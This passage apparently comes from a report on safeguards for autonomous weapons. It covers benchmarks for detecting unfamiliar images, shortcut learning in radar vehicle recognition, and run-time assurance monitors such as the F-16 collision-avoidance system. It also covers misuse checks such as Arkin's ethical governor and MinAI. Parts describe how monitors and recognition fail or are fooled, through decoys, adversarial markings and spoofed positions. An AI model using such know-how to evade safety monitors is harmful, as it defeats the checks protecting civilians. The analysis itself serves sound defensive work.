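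Researchers also report an error rate at a single threshold, called FPR95, but they define it in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, and FPR95 is the share of familiar images that raise false alarms. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. An FPR95 of 60 per cent means 60 false alarms per 100 familiar images under the first definition, but 60 misses per 100 unfamiliar images under the second. Engineers can set the second threshold using only familiar images, but they need unfamiliar images to set the first.

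### Results on photographs

OpenOOD combined many separate tests into one procedure. Its 2023 version covered about 40 methods and divided unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which do not. For ImageNet, the near group consisted of SSB-hard, with 49,000 photographs from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked photographs. With ordinary training, the best method had an AUROC of 78 per cent on the near group and 96 per cent on the far group. Part of this gap comes from the grouping itself, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well earlier detectors had performed on them.

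*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors on photographs, medical images, factory images and an added "extreme" group. The paper's own detector, PRISM, combines features from early and late layers of the network and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the result. The table gives some of the paper's AUROCs, in per cent, for ImageNet with ResNet-50, a common network design.

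| Unfamiliar images | Group | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | PRISM | Best of the 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 68.3 | 54.1 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| NINCO | Near | 76.7 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Plants and animals | Far | 84.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Textures | Far | 77.3 | 49.1 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Small pictures of clothing | Extreme | 81.2 | 22.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Extreme | 78.4 | 16.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

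The last column overstates the performance a user could expect, because different detectors scored best in different rows and nobody could have known beforehand which ones would. Even so, the highest average for the two near sets was only about 81 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82 per cent in 2023 with the same network design, after training it on altered versions of its images.

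Inputs that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect. The energy score rated handwritten digits as more familiar than ImageNet photographs about 84 per cent of the time. It averaged 89 per cent on the three far sets in 2023, but only 51 per cent on the same sets in 2026. The two tests used the same network design but trained it differently, so a published result may not hold even for a retrained copy of the same network.

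Detectors also perform very differently on different kinds of image. One that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, using weights fitted to examples of unfamiliar images, averaged 98 per cent on medical images but 54 per cent on ImageNet. Maximum softmax probability scored 91 per cent on one factory task and 40 per cent on video from keyhole surgery. PRISM varied least, with averages between 90 and 97 per cent on the three kinds of image. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector that compares each image with words for things outside the known classes, and reports an AUROC of 84 per cent on NINCO and 97 per cent on textures.

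Some apparent misses are labelling problems. Krumpl and colleagues found that SSB-hard treats "cruise liner" as unfamiliar although ImageNet has a class for ocean liners. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided this by having two annotators examine every image, with a third joining them to settle disagreements. They started from 2,597 ImageNet photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes, such as a small striped fish originally labelled as an electric ray.

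These photographs are a reasonable substitute for decoys, because the people who first labelled them were fooled. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight trained networks with 21 detectors each, setting the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. The best pairing of network and detector missed 64 per cent of the unfamiliar images, or about 420 of the 655. They also tried models that match images with text, and every combination of model and detector missed at least 51 per cent. For one large recent network, the lowest miss rate on these photographs was 3.8 times the lowest on NINCO.

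Even models trained on huge collections of images and captions fail to recognise many things. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 such models on 560 concepts, including unusual viewpoints and surroundings. A model was counted as recognising a concept if the match between image and phrase exceeded a threshold based on 2,000 ordinary images. Every model recognised fewer than 60 per cent of the 14,285 harder images. Average recognition rose from 23 per cent for models released in 2021 to 52 per cent for those from 2025, with a dip in 2023. Scores were low partly because Luo and colleagues had chosen the harder images for their weak match in an older model. The test did not measure whether a model could warn that it did not recognise something.

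### Radar and infrared images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from radar echoes, day or night and through cloud. MSTAR, a public American dataset of ten types of military vehicle, has been the main test of vehicle recognition in such images for more than 25 years. In the standard test, networks train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal. They are then tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, and now classify about 99 per cent of them correctly.

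Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of that score depended on the vehicles by blanking out the central part of every image and training a network on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers had known since the mid-2000s that the ground in MSTAR images reveals the vehicle type.

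This matters for tests of unknown vehicles, which researchers can build from MSTAR by training on some of the ten types and keeping the others as unfamiliar inputs. A detector may score well on such a test because it responds to unfamiliar ground around the new vehicles. That detector would raise no alert in battle if a new vehicle appeared on familiar ground. A convincing test would repeat the measurement with the ground removed from the images, as Shaya did for recognition.

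*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a newer dataset with more vehicles and more varied ground. It contains radar images of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene, and the paper gives the total as 194,324 images. Shaya notes that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate formats, and used 97,375 images. The vehicles are civilian cars, vans, buses and trucks, so the dataset is also relevant to whether a weapon might mistake civilian vehicles for something else.

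Shaya trained networks on 19,584 images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on 77,791 images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the surroundings raised the network's accuracy on new ground by eight percentage points, so they had been causing some of its errors. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8 per cent on whole images. As with the munition over snow, the vehicles are the same and the sensor works, but most of the answers are wrong.

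The angle of view has a similar effect. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the radar's downward viewing angle differed by 15 degrees from that of the nearest training images, 39 per cent when it differed by 30 degrees, and 26 per cent when it differed by 45. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same.

The result closest to an unknown-vehicle test concerned gaps in the training images. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15. Tested at 60 degrees, it recognised the 30 types 69 per cent of the time, so a user could easily have thought that it worked at that angle. But it recognised the other ten only 9 per cent of the time, and labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, it recognised the ten types 22 per cent of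 the time. With the 60-degree images, the network had apparently learned to classify anything at that angle as one of the 30 types it had been trained on there.

The experiment counted the names that the network chose and did not measure its confidence, although Shaya describes such errors as confident identifications of the wrong vehicle. The network also had no option to answer "unknown". An energy score or a Mahalanobis distance might have flagged some of these images. Shaya proposes a check that needs neither score. The radar's own angle is always available, so software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image for each possible vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Engineers can check a written limit like this directly, but Shaya did not test how many errors it would stop.

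Armed forces seldom have radar images of an opponent's vehicles from every side, so engineers fill the gaps with simulated ones. The SAMPLE dataset combines simulated and real radar images of ten types of military vehicle. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses it as a test of unfamiliar conditions because the two kinds of image differ substantially. The test shows whether recognition carries over from one kind to the other, but not whether a detector can identify the change. A detector fitted only to simulated images could flag every real one, including those that the network identifies correctly, making its alerts useless. If engineers loosened the threshold to prevent this, the detector might also accept real images of unknown vehicles.

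None of these benchmarks tests infrared or drone imagery, and their scores may not carry over to it, given the large differences between photographs, medical images and radar. An infrared camera records heat, so the same parked lorry can look darker than the road at dawn and brighter after its engine has run. Rain and wet ground also change the contrast. A useful test would first show the detector known vehicles in new weather and terrain, then new vehicles in known conditions, and report the two results separately. A combined score could hide the fact that a detector reacts to rain but not to a new vehicle, such as an ambulance.

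### Which errors a monitor should catch

All these scores measure how well a detector tells familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues object that the boundary between the two is a matter of choice, as when a photograph is gradually brightened until it is completely white. They would instead count how many of the network's errors a detector catches, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

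Guérin and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by combining three sets of small images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input each. Three of the nine were new classes, three were altered images (brightened, blurred or made coarser) and three were deliberate attacks, in which small changes to an image make the network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. Because they knew where each image came from, they could first simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. For new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar inputs were altered images or attacks, and it also rejected many correct answers.

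The 7 per cent depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 5 per cent of familiar images and, necessarily, every image from a new class. If a test has 10,000 of each, the network makes 10,500 errors and the perfect detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95 per cent. If only 200 of the 20,000 images are from new classes, the network makes 1,190 errors and the detector catches 200, or 17 per cent. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most mistakes happen on familiar ones, so the argument is stronger outside the laboratory.

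Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to catch unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which flags any image whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of the errors but not of the unfamiliar inputs. A buyer who relied on a benchmark score for one goal could therefore choose the wrong monitor for the other. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that worked best on the test data, which nobody in the field could know in advance.

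One network in the study misread 127 of its 50,000 training images, and monitors normally treat such images as examples of safe input. Leaving misread images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no increase in wrongly rejected answers.

There is still a case for detecting unfamiliar images. Before a weapon is approved, testers can measure how often its network misreads familiar images, and a commander can take that rate into account. Nobody has measured the rate for unfamiliar images, so a commander who is warned about them knows that the measured rate no longer applies.

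Zhu and colleagues make a similar criticism from what they call a human-centric perspective. They think a detector should reject an image when the network's answer differs from what a person would expect, and keep it otherwise. They use human annotators' labels to represent that expectation. Conventional benchmarks penalise a detector for flagging a misclassified image from a known class, although a user would want to know about the error.

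The definition of a familiar image changes which detector looks best. With one network, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 about 28 percentage points worse than that of a newer method, GradNorm, when all images from known classes counted as familiar. When only correctly classified images counted, it was about 17 points better. Zhu and colleagues then tested nine detectors, with 45 networks in all, on eight sets of images. Four sets contained new classes, and four contained known classes, including blurred, noisy or drawn versions. No detector consistently beat maximum softmax probability by much, and they concluded that the field may have overestimated its progress. Krumpl and colleagues later found this simple score far behind the best detectors, but they used the conventional definition, so their result does not show how it compares when only correctly classified images count as familiar.

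Maximum softmax probability, the older method, did as well as the newer ones but still made many errors. On one network, with a threshold that accepted 99 per cent of correctly classified training images, it made the wrong choice for 32 per cent of test images on average. That figure gives equal weight to rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one. In a weapon, accepting a wrong answer is far worse, because it may kill people in a misidentified bus, while rejecting a correct one may mean a missed target.

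Whether an alert about the tank in the snow is correct depends on the definition used. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' test, altered images of known classes count as familiar, so an alert about the snow would be a false alarm. For Guérin and Zhu, the alert is correct only if the network misidentifies the tank. If the weapon is approved only for summer use, the alert is correct whether or not the network identifies the tank correctly. Developers therefore have to decide what an alert is for before they can say how well a detector works.

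Some software, like the circling munition's, must first find objects in a wide scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes a common benchmark that scores only the objects the software marks, and counts every mark in an unfamiliar scene as an error, whatever is marked. An unknown object that the software never marks does not lower the score. The munition could still hit an ambulance that it overlooked beside a tank, and this kind of test would not record the failure to detect it.

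### Enemies, damaged sensors, secrecy and rare events

A benchmark's images are fixed, but an enemy can try one decoy after another and keep those that work. Guérin and colleagues used standard attacks aimed at the network. An enemy who knew about the monitor would look for images that deceive both the network and the monitor.

Tests of damaged sensors are also simplified. Researchers usually add blur, noise or brightness to clean pictures by computer. A camera in a munition may have frost, vibration and a failing heater all at once, and the damage may get worse during the flight. Tests on single, shuffled pictures leave out the order of the images, which could show this change.

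Secrecy prevents outsiders from filling these gaps. The energy score's results show how much a detector's performance depends on the exact network, and outsiders rarely have a military network, its training images or its alert threshold. A government could run the same tests on its own weapon, and the public scores are not a substitute for doing so.

The number of test images limits how low a miss rate a test can demonstrate. If a detector caught all 655 of the hardest photographs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent (3 ÷ 655, a standard approximation at 95 per cent confidence). To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the detector would have to catch every one of about 30,000 unfamiliar images, all from the same source as those it would receive in use.

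False alarms are a problem even in the existing data. In the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, unfamiliar photographs made up 1.3 per cent of the total. At the threshold they used, the best of the trained networks correctly flagged about 233 of them but also wrongly flagged about 2,400 familiar ones, so about 9 per cent of its alerts were correct.

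## Engineering trials of independent monitors, and checks against misuse

A detector's score can prevent harm only if a person or a machine acts on it. Aircraft engineers have built and flown systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it shortly before harm would occur. These systems work well against physical dangers such as flying into a mountain. It is much harder to build a monitor that can determine whether a weapon has a lawful target, or whether the person giving the orders is misusing it.

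### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, because the safety check happens while the system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a primary controller, which does the job, a monitor and a backup controller. The primary controller can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot. The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

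1. The primary controller proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor reads the position, speed and other measurements, and predicts whether the command would lead to a breach of a written limit.
3. If it would not, the command passes unchanged.
4. If it would, the backup controller takes over with a simple action such as stopping or climbing. In another design, a filter changes the command just enough to keep it safe.
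5. Once the danger has passed, the primary controller gets control back.

If there is time, the monitor can also warn a person or hand control to them before it resorts to the backup.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit it from two feet away, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller safe region, from which the backup action can still keep the system within its limits.

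Suppose the circling munition must not cross a certain line on the map. It flies at 50 metres a second and can turn with a radius of about 255 metres. If it is heading straight for the line, it travels another 255 metres forward before it is flying parallel to the line, and a one-second delay in starting the turn adds 50. The monitor must therefore command the turn at least 305 metres from the line. A tailwind of 10 metres a second increases that distance to about 400 metres, so a monitor that ignored the wind would let the munition cross the line by almost 100 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the engineers' model of it.

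The main advantage of an independent monitor is that engineers can verify it without understanding the primary controller. The monitor uses only the limits and the backup action, so its verification remains valid when they retrain the neural network. Testing the network alone is seldom enough. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours, which one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller.

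### What independence adds

A monitor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the system it watches. Suppose the munition's main software gives a dangerous command on 1 flight in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those commands. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through on 1 flight in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a blinded camera that the software and the monitor share, and the monitor misses all of these. A dangerous command then gets through on about 1 flight in 900.

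Giving the monitor its own sensor removes that cause, but others may remain. Two components with separate sensors can share a power supply, a clock or a map. They can also share a mistake in the specification, for example if both design teams assumed that the ground would never be white.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has tested run-time assurance for decades on the F-16 fighter, where the primary controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, but the student could not respond. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto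 GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The warning had failed only at the step that depended on a person. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) had argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that further large reductions in accidents would require systems that take control as well as warn.

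Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, explains how the system determines when to act. It takes the terrain heights ahead from a digital map, divides the terrain into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. It also predicts the path of a recovery started immediately, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times gravity and a climb. If the highest points in three bands are 3,000, 4,200 and 3,800 feet, and the recovery path would cross those bands at 5,000, 4,600 and 5,200 feet, the smallest gap is 400 feet. If the required margin is 500 feet, the system must act at once.

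The system has three design rules, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system takes over only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The second is not to impede the pilot's mission, which rules out nuisance interventions. The third is to prevent collisions. This order is sensible because pilots are likely to switch off a system that keeps taking control for no reason.

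Acting automatically also helps to prevent false alarms, because an alert that waits for a human response has to come earlier. The Arizona jet was falling at an average of at least 900 feet a second. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have had to come about 1,800 feet higher than an automatic recovery, at a height where a conscious pilot might still have intended to pull out.

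Testers measured the safety margin in time instead of distance, as the number of seconds between the start of an automatic recovery and the moment when recovery would be too late. They planned to simulate every run first and to begin flying with a margin of at least four seconds. On selected runs they would then reduce the margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. The plan covered dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight and different weapon loads.

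By 2009 an experimental F-16 had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 evaluation pilots, and in 1995 the system had saved that aircraft from a real crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the later test programme completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 more recoveries. Its final flight included typical accident scenarios and low-level flying to check for unwarranted activations, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The test recoveries show that the monitor and the manoeuvre work together across a wide range of flight conditions, but they are not prevented accidents, because crews set most of them up on purpose.

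Engineers made small changes after 2010 to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The F-35 fighter later received a very similar system, and the F-16 results allowed the 412th Test Wing, an Air Force test unit, to run fewer flight tests. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), Altunkaya and Ozkol still thought research had not sufficiently addressed the nuisance problem.

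The backup action also has to suit the aircraft. An F-16 can usually escape by pulling up, but a heavy transport may not climb fast enough to clear a ridge. A small munition with a weak motor might have the same difficulty. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* (Trombetta, 2016) and *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) describe flight tests of systems that consider several escape paths.

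Auto GCAS works independently of the pilot, but it relies on the aircraft's existing navigation equipment rather than additional sensors. If that equipment reports the wrong position, the system compares the flight path with the wrong part of the terrain map. The designers therefore added integrity checks and planned tests to measure how much error came from navigation, the map and the autopilot.

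### Monitoring a neural network

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, applied the same idea to neural networks in its Assured Autonomy programme. It did so because, according to the abstract of *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), current methods cannot verify and certify aircraft systems with learned components. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, attributes the difficulty to an aviation rule that software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour back to written requirements line by line, so they cannot easily rule out unintended behaviour.

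According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace and its partners demonstrated their solution on an aircraft taxiing task, using a Boeing system called Deep Taxi. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and this estimate guided the steering. Three monitors made the same estimate by conventional methods.

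| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the velocities that the satellite receiver reports | A satellite signal and position resets from the vision monitor |
| Vision | Finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection | A clear image |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | A good starting value from one of the other two |

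A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and another component then ordered normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down before halting reduced unnecessary stops, because it gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres a second, but about 6 metres from 5 metres a second.

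A fourth monitor detected out-of-distribution inputs by checking whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. It was meant to help the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a slowdown or halt. Direct measurements of position triggered the slowdown or halt.

The team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team chose these failures and made only a few runs, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often the monitors would miss a failure.

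The three conventional monitors were only partly independent. If the vision monitor mistook another painted line for the centreline, it could pass the error to the satellite monitor, and either could pass it to the inertial one. An inertial estimate also drifts. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces a 2-metre position error after 20 seconds. That is the largest distance from the centreline that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) allowed in a study of a taxiing unmanned aircraft.

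*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a later demonstration in which a test aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The assurance software predicted the test aircraft's path along each route and the other aircraft's path, checked whether each route kept enough distance, and selected a plan. The trials included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. Cofer gives no intervention or failure rates for these trials.

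The team also used a mathematical tool to search a Boeing collision-avoidance network for bad behaviour. The search showed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor that predicts the distance between the two aircraft can catch such an error without information about what in the network caused it.

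Trials with people on board continued in 2025, when Boeing engineers at a NASA airfield sent digital taxi instructions to a Cessna Caravan. The crew accepted each instruction, then either taxied by hand or switched on the automatic system. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the tests were part of a project with the European Union's aviation regulator to work out what rules safety-related AI should meet. Researchers are also adding detectors to landing systems. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that combines a network that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images with a test for outlying measurements.

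### Detectors in a safety case

Before engineers put any such system into use, they normally have to make a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues explain in their review that this argument holds only inside the operating envelope, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs is needed to detect when the system leaves it. For the munition, the safety case might claim that it will not attack over untested ground. That claim would need evidence that the detector recognises such ground, that the fallback works and that both are fast enough.

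Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a demand for "a robust OOD detector". They distinguish filters, which are part of the recognition model, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. Filters use less computing power, but their performance depends closely on the model's. Wrappers provide a more independent check, although they may still use the same camera as the model.

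The review criticises studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1 per cent. The review also favours detectors that ignore differences irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under a black ceiling, but a general detector may raise an alert. Too many such alerts slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

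Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it might take. The munition's attack sequence left one second to spare, so a detector that usually takes a tenth of a second but sometimes takes two seconds would meet a requirement on average running time and still deliver some warnings too late.

### Why the ground is easier to monitor than a target's lawfulness

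A ground-collision monitor has an unusually easy task. Surveyors can map a mountain years in advance, and it does not move and is not camouflaged. Software can measure the danger as a distance, calculated from position and speed. Everybody agrees on what counts as a crash, and climbing away is nearly always safe.

Whether a person or vehicle is a lawful target depends on facts that no sensor measures directly. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender or a farmer guarding his sheep. A vehicle may stop being a lawful target when its crew is wounded. A commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and informed people may disagree about the result.

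This weakens the main argument for run-time assurance, which is that the monitor is simpler than the system it watches. Cofer asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can when the monitor checks a position on a runway. But a monitor that checks whether the munition has found a tank must also recognise tanks, so it needs software about as complex as the munition's own and can make similar mistakes.

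*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating how reliably a weapon tells combatants from civilians as a simple measure. The same criticism applies to claims that a monitor is reliable, because a single figure for clear daylight is little evidence of how the monitor performs in smoke or against decoys.

### Identity, tampering and approved limits

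Checks against misuse work best when they compare a request with something that somebody wrote down beforehand.

| Form of misuse | What a check can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised user | Wrong credentials, altered software, broken seals | A thief with a valid card and code |
| An authorised user outside the approved task or area | A place, time or target type outside the approval | A false description of a target inside the approved area |
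| An unlawful order | A listed hospital, a visible emblem, a recognised sign of surrender | Unmarked civilians, a hidden motive, excessive expected harm |

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of such checks for armed robots, called a responsibility advisor. A user entered a name, a military identity number and the date of their latest training, and a server standing in for a military network verified them. The training date is useful because it can reveal a genuine soldier who has not learned the current rules. But none of the three items is secret, so a fielded weapon would need something harder to steal or copy, such as a card combined with a code and a fingerprint. Even that would not detect an authorised user acting under threat.

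A checksum can catch accidental damage to software, but an attacker who changes the software can calculate a new checksum. A digital signature protects better against tampering because it is harder to forge. The manufacturer or headquarters signs the software and the mission file with a secret key, and the weapon rejects any file whose signature does not match. A matching signature proves only that someone with the key approved the file, and that person could be dishonest or have stolen the key.

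The weapon can check the task and area in each order against a signed approval that the operator cannot edit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar check for cars. Earlier monitors mostly checked for collisions and other dangers to the vehicle. This framework also checks whether a command keeps the car out of restricted areas and leaves it able to finish its mission. Arkin and colleagues let the user choose only from missions that a commander had already approved, and proposed entering the permitted attack zones as constraints.

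Such a check would block an order to send the munition to a town outside its zone, but it would not detect that an officer had recorded a family's house inside the zone as an enemy command post. It also depends on a correct position, which an enemy can falsify with the slowly drifting satellite signal described earlier. If headquarters approves a whole province for a month, the check may block few orders.

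### The ethical governor

An unlawful order is harder to detect because the person who gives it may have every necessary permission. Arkin and colleagues give "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether an armed robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. Their ethical governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, would make the refusal. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

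The governor uses two sets of written rules. Prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys in a certain zone, come from the mission. The governor permits an attack only if the target has been identified with enough certainty, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination with the least expected damage to civilians, and blocks the attack if that damage is still too high for the target's importance. If it blocks an attack, it notifies the operator of the rule that applied.

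Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might still have died.

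The simulations tested the governor's reasoning with invented figures for the weapons and largely assumed that objects would be identified correctly. If the munition's network labels a farm trailer as a tank, the governor will treat it as a tank, even though its reasoning is correct. Most of the risk comes from this assumption, because recognition on new terrain was poor in the radar tests described earlier. The governor would be more dependable when its facts come from a map, such as a hospital's registered position.

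### MinAI and its critics

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue that the governor attempts too much. Software that reasons about everything the law permits or requires may introduce fatal errors, especially when rules conflict. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which can only refuse to attack. A person chooses the target in the normal way, and the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects something on a short list, such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. An earlier paper on the idea, *AI in Weapons*, calls this refusal a failsafe and rates the recognition problems from easy to difficult. Checking a hospital's coordinates is much easier than recognizing whether a soldier lying on the ground is wounded.

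MinAI resembles the successful aircraft systems more than the governor does, because it has a few fixed limits and a simple backup action. Its weak point is again recognition. A red cross in a camera image may be small, faded or half hidden, and the software that looks for it will probably be a neural network that engineers cannot fully verify.

Critics object that fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that a distinctive emblem attracts attention, so armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. MinAI also responds only to protected objects that the strike's planners did not expect, so planners who already know that an emblem is false can tell the weapon to expect it. But this would also let a commander who wanted to attack a real hospital declare its emblem expected. Galliott and Scholz want the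 weapon to log its action for later review, which might expose such a declaration but would not prevent the strike.

Attackers might also fool the recognition software with markings that people hardly notice. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a network classified every sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Another team's software, which first had to find the sign in the scene, recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works at every distance and angle, but that more research is needed. They also want public access to MinAI's code and images so that many people can test them. Publication would help defenders find weaknesses, but it would also let attackers practise on the same material.

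The other main objection is that the software would wrongly refuse some attacks. Suppose an unexpected emblem is present in 1 of every 1,000 attacks, and the software catches 90 per cent of emblems but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of attacks where there is none. In 100,000 attacks it would stop 90 of the 100 strikes on marked sites but also 999 others, so only about 8 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

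Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a refusal. If the munition can circle while a person checks the image, stopping 90 attacks on protected places may justify 999 delays. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot doesn't need to defend itself, so civilian lives can take priority over its survival. That argument is much weaker when the weapon is protecting people, for instance by shooting down a missile aimed at a crowded ship.

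### When the operator is the misuser

An operator who deliberately orders the weapon to attack civilians will dismiss any alert, or use it to learn which rule he has to get around. The weapon therefore has to block the order, require another person's consent, or report the order to someone the operator does not control.

Arkin and colleagues combine all three. If the governor blocks an attack, the operator can override it only with a "two-key" procedure: two authorised people must send separate, validated messages in the right order. Neither message may come from the platform that launches the weapon. Before the override takes effect, the operator must read and acknowledge each rule that the attack would break. One person can cancel an attack without explanation, so the safeguard does not delay an emergency stop. They include the override because a commander might face an imminent catastrophe,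 but they generally advise against using one and suggest that leaving it out may be wiser.

Requiring two keys stops a single rogue operator, but not two people acting together. Arkin and colleagues would ideally give the second key to the operator's immediate superior, but it provides no check if that superior gave the unlawful order. A legal officer or a separate headquarters would be a better choice, although finding one takes time that a unit under fire may not have.

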